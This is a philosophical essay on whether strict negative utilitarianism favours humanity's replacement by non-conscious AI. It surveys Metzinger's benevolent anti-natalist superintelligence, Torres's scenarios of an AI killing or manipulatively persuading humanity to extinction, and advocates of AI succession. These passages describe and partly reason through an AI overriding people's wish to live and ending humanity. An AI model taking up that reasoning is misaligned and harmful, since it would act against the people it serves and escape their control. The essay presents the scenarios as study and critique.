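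Hoel wants AI to be non-conscious so that humanity stays in charge. He argues that machines without consciousness could not be ends in themselves, so neither they nor their human allies would have a reason to replace us for the machines' sake. A strict negative utilitarian would agree that such machines have no welfare to promote. But making them non-conscious would also make replacement look better to her, since it removes the best reason to fear that their world would be worse than ours, which is that the machines might suffer.

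### What humanity might do if it survived

The comparison so far has assumed that people will stay on Earth and live much as they do now, causing 100 units of suffering. But humans might also spread suffering through space. They could settle other planets and take farms with them, create digital workers who suffer, or run simulations for entertainment. If there is a 2% chance that humanity would cause 10,000 units of suffering this way, the expected total for human survival rises from 100 to 298, and the break-even probability for the machines rises from 1% to nearly 3%.

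Slavery and factory farming are evidence that people will tolerate suffering on a vast scale when it suits them. We can only guess whether they would do the same in other solar systems, or whether a machine civilization would treat its workers worse than we would. Someone could accept every argument about suffering machines and still think the human future is the greater danger.

Wild animals complicate the comparison further. In a discussion with 80,000 Hours, Mogensen associates the view that suffering outweighs happiness in nature with Yew-Kwang Ng and Tomasik. One argument for this view is that many animals have large numbers of offspring, most of which die young. Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that wild animals' lives are good on balance, and Mogensen sees no especially strong reason to think otherwise. The early deaths are well documented, but it is much less certain what a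 newly hatched fish feels when it dies. This disagreement matters less to a strict negative utilitarian than to a classical one, since both sides accept that wild animals suffer a great deal.

Animal suffering affects the ranking only if humans and machines would change it by different amounts. Suppose wild animals would suffer 500 units if everyone left them alone. If neither humans nor machines changed this, the 500 units would appear on both sides and cancel out. If people eventually learned to relieve 150 of those units, human survival would contain 450 units in all, 350 from wild animals and 100 from other sources. A non-conscious successor that ignored the animals would contain 500, so human survival would rank higher even though the machines felt nothing. If the machines covered the Earth with factories and no animals survived, the successor would contain zero units.

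Vinding (2015), in *Anti-natalism and the future of suffering*, argues that humanity must engage with the world to minimize suffering, rather than simply opt out. Knutsson cites him for the possibility that surviving humans may reduce the suffering of wild animals, and notes that if humans alone died out, there would be more room for such animals. Vinding's hope is reasonable, but people have so far made little deliberate effort to help animals in the wild.

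If all sentient life on Earth disappeared, it might evolve again, a possibility Acton and Watkins raised when they defended Popper. Extinction might therefore interrupt sentient life for a long time rather than end it. Sentient beings have evolved on Earth before, so we know it can happen, but we can't infer from one planet's history how likely it would be a second time. A new civilization might also fail to appear before the Earth became uninhabitable.

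The possibility that sentient life could evolve again would count in favour of a non-conscious successor over an extinction that left the planet unattended. Machines occupying the Earth could prevent sentient life from returning, intentionally or not. The successor and an empty universe therefore rank equally only if sentient life never evolves again in the empty universe.

If humans never left Earth, aliens might settle the same part of space and cause more suffering than we would have. Suppose human expansion would cause 1,000 units of suffering, and there is a one-in-four chance that aliens would otherwise take our place. Human expansion would then reduce expected suffering only if the aliens would cause more than 4,000 units. Nobody has any evidence that aliens exist, or of how kind they would be. A machine successor might expand just as quickly as humans, so this argument gives little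 reason to prefer either one.

Knutsson mentions stranger possibilities, including that our descendants might affect how many new universes come into existence. He doesn't predict that these will happen or claim to know whether, overall, they suggest that replacement would reduce suffering. Researchers can at least examine the systems whose consciousness is in doubt, but nobody can examine an alien empire or a second evolution of life on Earth, and it would be a mistake to let guesses about them outweigh everything else.

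### Why suffering reducers work on safer AI

Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours observes that people sympathetic to negative utilitarianism generally don't favour working to cause human extinction. One of their reasons, she says, is that most possible futures contain far less suffering than the universe could hold, because nobody is trying to produce it. On this view, extinction in place of one of those futures would prevent very little suffering compared with averting one of the worst futures.

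In the running example, ending humanity painlessly would prevent 100 units of suffering. If there were also a 2% chance of a future with a million units, reducing that chance to 1% would prevent 10,000 units on average, a hundred times as much.

This reasoning overlooks that a complete extinction that left no machines behind would also prevent a terrible future caused by humans or their machines. It would remove the entire 2% chance, worth 20,000 units, as well as the other 100 units. The argument against seeking extinction therefore depends on Tomasik's point that AI, the technology most likely to kill everyone, could also fill space with suffering minds. Someone who tried to bring about extinction could not count on an outcome without them. Failed attempts would also destroy the cooperation with other people that suffering reducers need.

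By contrast, almost everybody has a reason to want safer AI. Tomasik calls AI safety and policy an important area where altruists can make a "positive-sum impact". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* recommends that altruists focus on futures in which information technology has replaced biological human minds as the dominant force. Sotala and Gloor expect that work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act on human values, would generally reduce s-risks, since most people don't want vast amounts of suffering.

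The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. An AI that faithfully obeyed a sadist could cause extreme suffering, while an AI that nobody controlled might fill the galaxy with machines that felt nothing. A strict negative utilitarian would consider the second outcome fortunate, even though it would be a catastrophe for someone who wants a flourishing human future.

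Sotala and Gloor therefore suggest precautions against the worst failures. One is a fallback goal, a simple and modest aim that an AI would adopt if its main goal failed certain safety checks. Designers would have to choose this goal carefully, because if it were to reduce suffering, a rival AI could threaten to create suffering to get its way.

They also discuss a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If an AI had a complete description of what humans value and tried to achieve as much of it as possible, a single error that replaced a plus sign with a minus could make it pursue the exact opposite. Yudkowsky suggests never giving an AI such a description, so that it would lack the information to work out what people would find worse than death. This might mean giving up some of the benefits of a perfect utopia, which a suffering reducer would accept more readily than most people.

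Sotala and Gloor recommend research into the biological and computational basis of suffering, which could show whether suffering subroutines are a realistic danger. They also mention David Pearce's idea of minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would move from good feelings to better ones and never need pain. For example, a robot with such a mind would move away from a fire because it would feel even better elsewhere.

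Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, recommends concentrating on s-risks, including those that could arise from failed AI alignment. He doesn't think preventing human extinction is a promising way to reduce suffering, particularly if it makes space colonization more likely. Vinding is more hopeful about what people could do if they survived. But a suffering reducer who followed either of them would work to reduce future suffering and would not use Smart's weapon.

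## What do suffering-focused thinkers say about replacement by AI?

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that cares about people, understands them better than they understand themselves, and concludes that it would be best if no more of them came into existence. Suffering reducers who work on AI safety mostly fear a careless or hostile machine instead.

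### The machine's reasoning

The scenario sets aside the usual worries about AI. The machine has all human knowledge at its disposal and thinks better than people do about everything, including ethics, so they accept it as a moral authority. It respects their interests and the values they gave it. It also knows how their minds work, and it reasons roughly as follows:

1. Sentient beings on Earth suffer, and fail to get what they want, much more often than they notice, because evolution built self-deception into their nervous systems. Hardly any of them achieve even a neutral balance over a lifetime.
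2. Suffering is not the mirror image of joy. It involves an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control.
3. People dimly recognize this, since they think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier. They value happiness, but implicitly they value reducing suffering more.
4. In present circumstances, an altruistic machine should therefore minimize suffering instead of maximizing happiness.
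5. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. So non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.

The machine also knows that people can't accept this conclusion because they have an "existence bias", a drive to prolong their own existence at almost any cost. The story ends when the machine decides to act benevolently. Metzinger doesn't describe what it does next, but he says antinatalists generally don't call for killing anyone. He later imagines the machine trying to convince people that it is time for a peaceful end.

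He offers the scenario as a thought experiment to show that a machine could arrive at antinatalism through compassion and careful reasoning, without any fault in its goals. He says it is "not a prediction" and assigns it no probability.

The argument rests mostly on its first step, the claim that hardly any life reaches a neutral balance of happiness and suffering. If that is true, even a classical utilitarian, who doesn't treat suffering as more urgent than happiness, would prefer a world without people. Metzinger accepts that the premise might be false. The machine's intelligence is no evidence for it, because he stipulates what the machine discovers. He asks how we would argue against a superintelligence that gently pointed out such results, and we could start by asking for its data.

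He also does not specify what kind of suffering-focused view the machine would hold. It might consider non-existence the best possible state or only the lesser evil, and it might give avoiding suffering absolute or only relative priority.

### Would the machine itself suffer?

The superintelligence would outlive the last people. Metzinger thinks a fully rational machine would have no difficulty ending its own existence, since it would lack the bias that makes people cling to theirs. If it shut itself down and no animals remained, it would leave an empty universe. If it kept running and felt nothing, it would be a non-conscious successor. Strict negative utilitarianism ranks these two outcomes equally, so it would permit the machine to choose either.

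Whether the machine is conscious matters a great deal. Metzinger asks whether it might "already have solved the problem of conscious suffering for itself", but he doesn't answer. If it were conscious and had not solved that problem, its own argument would give it a reason to include itself among the beings that would be better off not existing.

Outside the thought experiment, he has argued for years for a moratorium on what he calls synthetic phenomenology, the creation of artificial consciousness. He thinks people should not even risk creating it, because they might recklessly increase suffering in the universe. He calls the smallest unit of suffering a "negative self-model moment", in which a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it. These moments could multiply quickly because software is easy to copy. For example, if a million copies of one program each went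 through a thousand such moments, they would add a billion in total.

AI researchers have often asked him why it should be impossible to build a self-conscious machine that reliably doesn't suffer. He thinks this is a good question and that governments should fund research on it. The moratorium would restrict machine consciousness but not intelligence, so it would not prevent anyone from building a non-conscious successor. But someone can want machines to feel nothing without wanting them to replace humans.

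### Bias or value?

Metzinger considers existence bias the deepest of our cognitive biases. When people are unsure what to do, they almost always try to stay alive, even when this isn't rational, because evolution has made survival a biological imperative. He connects the bias with what the Buddha called *bhava-tanhā*, the craving for existence. Because of this bias, he expects that humanity would immediately declare war on a machine like the one he describes.

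He also denies that there are moral facts for the machine to discover, so it can only look for the best way to make people's existing intuitions consistent. This creates a difficulty for the argument, because the machine counts the intuition that suffering is urgent as evidence of what people value but dismisses their wish to go on living as a bias, although both have an evolutionary history. Someone could equally trust the wish to live and explain away the urgency of suffering as evolution's way of keeping animals out of danger. Brain science can explain where each attitude came from, but that doesn't settle which one should give way.

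Gloor makes a more general version of this criticism in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*. He thinks the concept of existence bias has "substantial merit", but that the scenario leaves out life goals and what people find meaningful. He also doubts that there is a single correct way to teach a machine ethics. The machine's makers would first have to decide what they meant by "ethics" or "altruism", and its conclusions would depend on that decision. Using Brian Tomasik's words, he compares the hope that AI will solve ethics for us to expecting mathematics to do it.

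Metzinger's machine can reach its conclusion only if its makers chose a way of inferring people's values that allows it. Suppose the machine learns from people's choices, and a woman with a painful chronic illness keeps taking the treatment that prolongs her life. If the machine treats her choices as showing what she values, it will conclude that she values staying alive, and it can never conclude that she is biased. The makers could instead tell it to work out what she would want if she were better informed and more consistent. It might then decide that her wish to live is a mistake, or that her complaints about the pain are, depending on which of her attitudes it uses to correct the others.

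Gloor considers how people should treat a machine's moral reasoning if it might conclude that their preference for continued existence over relief from suffering is a bias. He sees a danger in ruling out that conclusion in advance, because past generations were often confident about moral views that now look terrible. He also sees a danger in leaving the question completely open, because the machine might arrive at a kind of moral progress unrelated to anything people care about. He suggests that people might accept the conclusion if the machine could eventually persuade them by argument alone, without trickery. If it could not, they would have to decide whether to trust its method or their own judgement that the outcome was unacceptable.

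### A future that other people could accept

Metzinger describes an alternative, "Scenario 2". Lives may now contain more suffering than we notice, but perhaps people could change that. Meditation, new drugs or brain technology might make their lives truly worth living, and the superintelligence might help by changing how their brains work. It might even free them from the opposition between pleasure and pain. But if all 7.3 billion people alive when he wrote became "vegan Buddhas", wild animals would still suffer, and he doubts that even a superintelligence could free them from it.

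If technology removed all suffering, even a strict negative utilitarian would no longer rank human survival below the non-conscious successor and the empty universe. They could then support Scenario 2 without accepting any additional suffering, and almost everyone else would much prefer it.

Gloor bases his own proposal on this kind of agreement. He thinks an altruistic plan for a future with advanced AI should have as much support as possible, lead to comparatively little suffering, and include safeguards against catastrophic failure. The need for broad support "most probably rules out universal anti-natalism", but is compatible with Scenario 2 if people with many different values would recognize the result as close to utopia.

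He deliberately asks for little suffering instead of none. Some people's idea of a good life includes rock climbing, which brings sore muscles and the occasional fear of falling. He thinks it would be extremely uncooperative for suffering reducers to object to this. He compares someone who complains about traces of suffering in utopia to a spoiled child who survives a car crash, is given a new car the next day and dislikes its colour.

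Even a strict negative utilitarian might agree with Gloor's proposal, as some invented figures show. Suppose that a popular utopia would contain 5 units of suffering and has an even chance of success, while a painless world that most people oppose has a 1% chance. If either plan fails, the future will contain 1,000 units. The expected suffering is then about 500 units under the popular plan and 990 under the painless one. The negative utilitarian would still rank a non-conscious successor above the popular utopia, because the successor would contain no suffering. Gloor's proposal is about what to aim for when other people have different values, so it doesn't change that ranking.

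It is hard to know how many people would support either scenario. Neither Caviola and colleagues nor Spears asked about AI replacing humanity in their surveys, so their results can't test Metzinger's prediction of war. Philosophers' answers about consequentialism don't show what they think about extinction. None of these surveys identifies people who would accept replacement because it would end suffering. To find them, pollsters would have to ask for reasons, since people could also accept replacement because they hoped for wiser minds or disliked humanity.

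### If an AI ended humanity

Torres applies the distinction between going extinct and being extinct to a superintelligence that ends humanity. It could do so by killing people with drones or engineered diseases, by killing everyone instantly, or by convincing people of Benatar's view that being born is a harm. In the last case, people would stop having children and humanity would die out over about 120 years.

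| What the AI does | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades everyone, by good arguments, to stop having children | Nothing bad has happened | A very great loss | A very good outcome |
| Kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Very bad if death harms those who die | Very bad, mostly because of the lost future | The killing is bad, but the world afterwards is better |
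| Kills everyone violently | Terrible | Terrible, and the lost future is worse still | Terrible, but the world afterwards is better |

People who hold any of the three views can therefore oppose a violent takeover, and Torres thinks nearly everyone does. They disagree most about cases where people are persuaded to let humanity end. Further-loss theorists would find little consolation in the last people having chosen freely, whereas most pro-extinctionists would consider such a choice the ideal way for humanity to end.

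The Gaia Liberation Front has called for using engineered pathogens to kill all humans, but its aim is to protect the rest of the living world from humanity, not to spare people suffering. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out," shares the concern for the environment but rejects any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short.

Torres also points out that extinction can cause a kind of suffering that other disasters don't. People facing extinction couldn't comfort one another by saying, as people often do now, that it's not the end of the world. Samuel Scheffler thinks many people would lose their attachment to much of what gives their lives value if they knew that humanity was about to end. Even a voluntary extinction might therefore be miserable, though perhaps less so for people who had chosen it.

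The persuasion case depends heavily on how the machine persuades people. Torres introduces it with an AI that has a superhuman talent for social manipulation, but says that equivalence theorists would accept the result if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced. The people being persuaded would find it difficult to tell good arguments from manipulation, because a machine that could convince anyone of anything would get just as much agreement for a bad argument. They would therefore have good reason to be suspicious if everyone suddenly agreed. Gloor's test of persuasion without trickery has the same problem.

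Torres holds suffering-focused beliefs but does not want humanity to be replaced. Torres thinks that suffering counts for more than happiness and that the world is probably in a very bad state, and has some sympathy with the arguments for extinction. But Torres mostly holds an equivalence view, is not a pro-extinctionist, and wants people to prevent catastrophes that could kill everyone, because such catastrophes would cause suffering and early deaths.

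### People who want AI to take over

People who openly welcome AI successors usually care most about what those successors would achieve or enjoy, as with Torbjörn Tännsjö's blissful robots. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that once we can design artificial creatures whose lives would be significantly better than ours, we should engineer our own extinction and give them the planet's resources.

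He starts from the common belief that it is wrong to do great harm to future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, as when people worsen global warming for economic gain. He thinks it is hard to accept this without also accepting that we should greatly benefit future generations when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. Human beings age, hurt one another and want things they can't have. Artificial creatures might be wise, kind and permanently healthy, and the land and energy that support human lives could support better ones. He concludes that it would be better for the next generations to be artificial.

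Under Shiller's proposal, each human generation could be smaller than the one before, without anyone using force or committing suicide. The last people would have their artificial descendants for company, which would help with Benatar's problem of a final generation growing old alone. Shiller claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", but not that anyone has a duty to do it.

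Consciousness is essential to Shiller's argument. He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that fall in love and feel joy, and he calls this assumption "integral". If the creatures felt nothing, he would consider the project a failure, because nobody would be living the better lives that are supposed to justify the change. A strict negative utilitarian would prefer machines that felt nothing to Shiller's creatures. He allows that a good life may need obstacles and a real chance of failure, so his creatures would probably suffer now and then.

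Suffering does play some part in his case. In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that we should also remove all animal life from Earth, which would end the immense suffering of wild animals. But he would replace the animals with beings who had excellent lives, whereas a strict negative utilitarian has no reason to replace them.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton makes a different kind of argument. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that succession to digital intelligence or to augmented humans was inevitable. He reasoned that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

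None of this shows that succession would be good, and Sutton agreed that there could be bad outcomes. His reasons for welcoming it are about the history of the universe. In his view, stars formed from dust, then planets formed, and life arose on them. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people are beginning to design intelligent beings that can design others. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he says we should embrace this with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

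Patel objected that being related to our successors wouldn't be enough to reassure us, because the Nazis were human and we would be alarmed to learn that future generations would be like them. Sutton replied that people have limited control over the long-term future and should not feel entitled to it, but he agreed that change should be voluntary.

Sutton's argument for succession and his reasons for pride don't require the successor to be conscious, so a non-conscious one that designed ever better machines would seem to satisfy both. But *What is the future of AI alignment?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports that he also thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. It seems hard to wrong a machine by enslaving it if nothing could be good or bad for it, so he may be assuming that the successors will have interests of their own.

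Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organizes events about what he calls a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would prefer that it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes one he held in New York in September 2025, with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. In Vox's paraphrase of his talk, consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and AI might carry it much further than humanity can and create forms of bliss that we can't imagine. On this account, a successor that felt nothing would fail to carry consciousness forward.

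In *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, Faggella interviews the cosmologist Martin Rees. According to the episode's notes, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be wasting the chance of a much more diverse future, not losing our species. A strict negative utilitarian would reverse the title's condition, because successors could suffer only if they were conscious. If she were willing to step aside for machines at all, she would want to be sure that they weren't conscious.

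### Does attachment to humanity block replacement?

In *Eigenism*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) criticizes what he calls "the temptation of replacement". If contented digital minds need fewer resources than people and are easier to keep happy, utilitarianism seems to imply that we should use our resources for them instead of us. He worries that utilitarians might do nothing while economic forces gradually reduced human influence, or even release rogue AIs to prevent people from keeping control.

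His alternative is that an agent should care about others in proportion to how much of the agent's own identity they carry, including its memories, relationships and values. It multiplies each being's well-being, *w*, by its connectedness to the agent, *c*, and adds up the results:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

If a mother's connectedness to her daughter is 0.3 and the daughter's well-being is 50, the daughter contributes 15 to the mother's total. An unfamiliar digital mind with the same well-being but a connectedness of 0.0001 contributes 0.005, so it would take 3,000 such minds to make up for losing the daughter. Hendrycks also divides the credit for shared features among everyone who has them, so creating trillions of similar minds would not increase the total proportionally.

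This argument answers people who want to replace us with happier strangers, but it doesn't work against someone who thinks human lives contain too much suffering. If the daughter's well-being were −50, she would contribute −15, and a closer connection to her mother would lower the total further. A machine that felt nothing would contribute zero, even with a perfect copy of the daughter's memories, provided that well-being requires experience, which Hendrycks leaves open. If most human lives were as bad as Metzinger's machine rates them, Hendrycks's formula would also rank a non-conscious successor above human survival.

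### Successors as a last resort

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think humanity has great value and that its extinction would be a loss to the universe. They propose artificial successors only as a fallback if a slow disaster, such as climate change or an incurable virus, is about to kill everyone. People could then build humanoid robots that imitate particular individuals, including their voices, memories and tastes. The idea comes partly from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which the mother of a seriously ill girl hopes a robot will take her daughter's place.

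They would prefer conscious successors but think these can't be created at present. They argue that robots without experience would still preserve part of what was valuable about humanity. Such robots could behave morally, as Klara does when she gives up a component she needs for her friend's sake. They might also be able to restart life from simple chemicals and guide its evolution until beings like us existed again.

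For a strict negative utilitarian, that last possibility is a reason not to build the robots, because bringing back sentient life would bring back suffering too. An empty universe would be safer, unless sentient life was likely to evolve there again without help.

A published reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, questions whether the robots would preserve much. It asks how many of us would accept extra years of life spent like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished a great novel that nobody would ever consciously read. Few people would, and the reply suggests that a world of non-conscious machines making endless progress in science and art would have the same defect. It also suggests that preventing extinction might be a better use of effort than preparing successors.

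Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that even a superintelligence that destroyed humanity might be a successor of sorts, since it would carry on much of what people had been and done. According to the reply, this is unlikely. In the standard scenarios, the AI that takes over is "typically non-conscious" and relentlessly pursues a goal that people gave it, in a way they never intended. For example, it might give everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. People would have designed it as a tool, so there is little reason to expect it to have the qualities they would want in a successor. These scenarios reflect how people usually imagine a takeover and aren't evidence that a real takeover AI would be non-conscious.

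The sleepwalker example supports the judgement that activity without experience has little value. Strict negative utilitarians agree, but they disagree with the reply about what to do. The reply concludes that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious, so it is timely to discuss how engineers might create machine consciousness, how to test for it, and what the ethical pitfalls would be. Metzinger's moratorium would stop that project before it began, because a machine capable of enjoyment might also be able to suffer.
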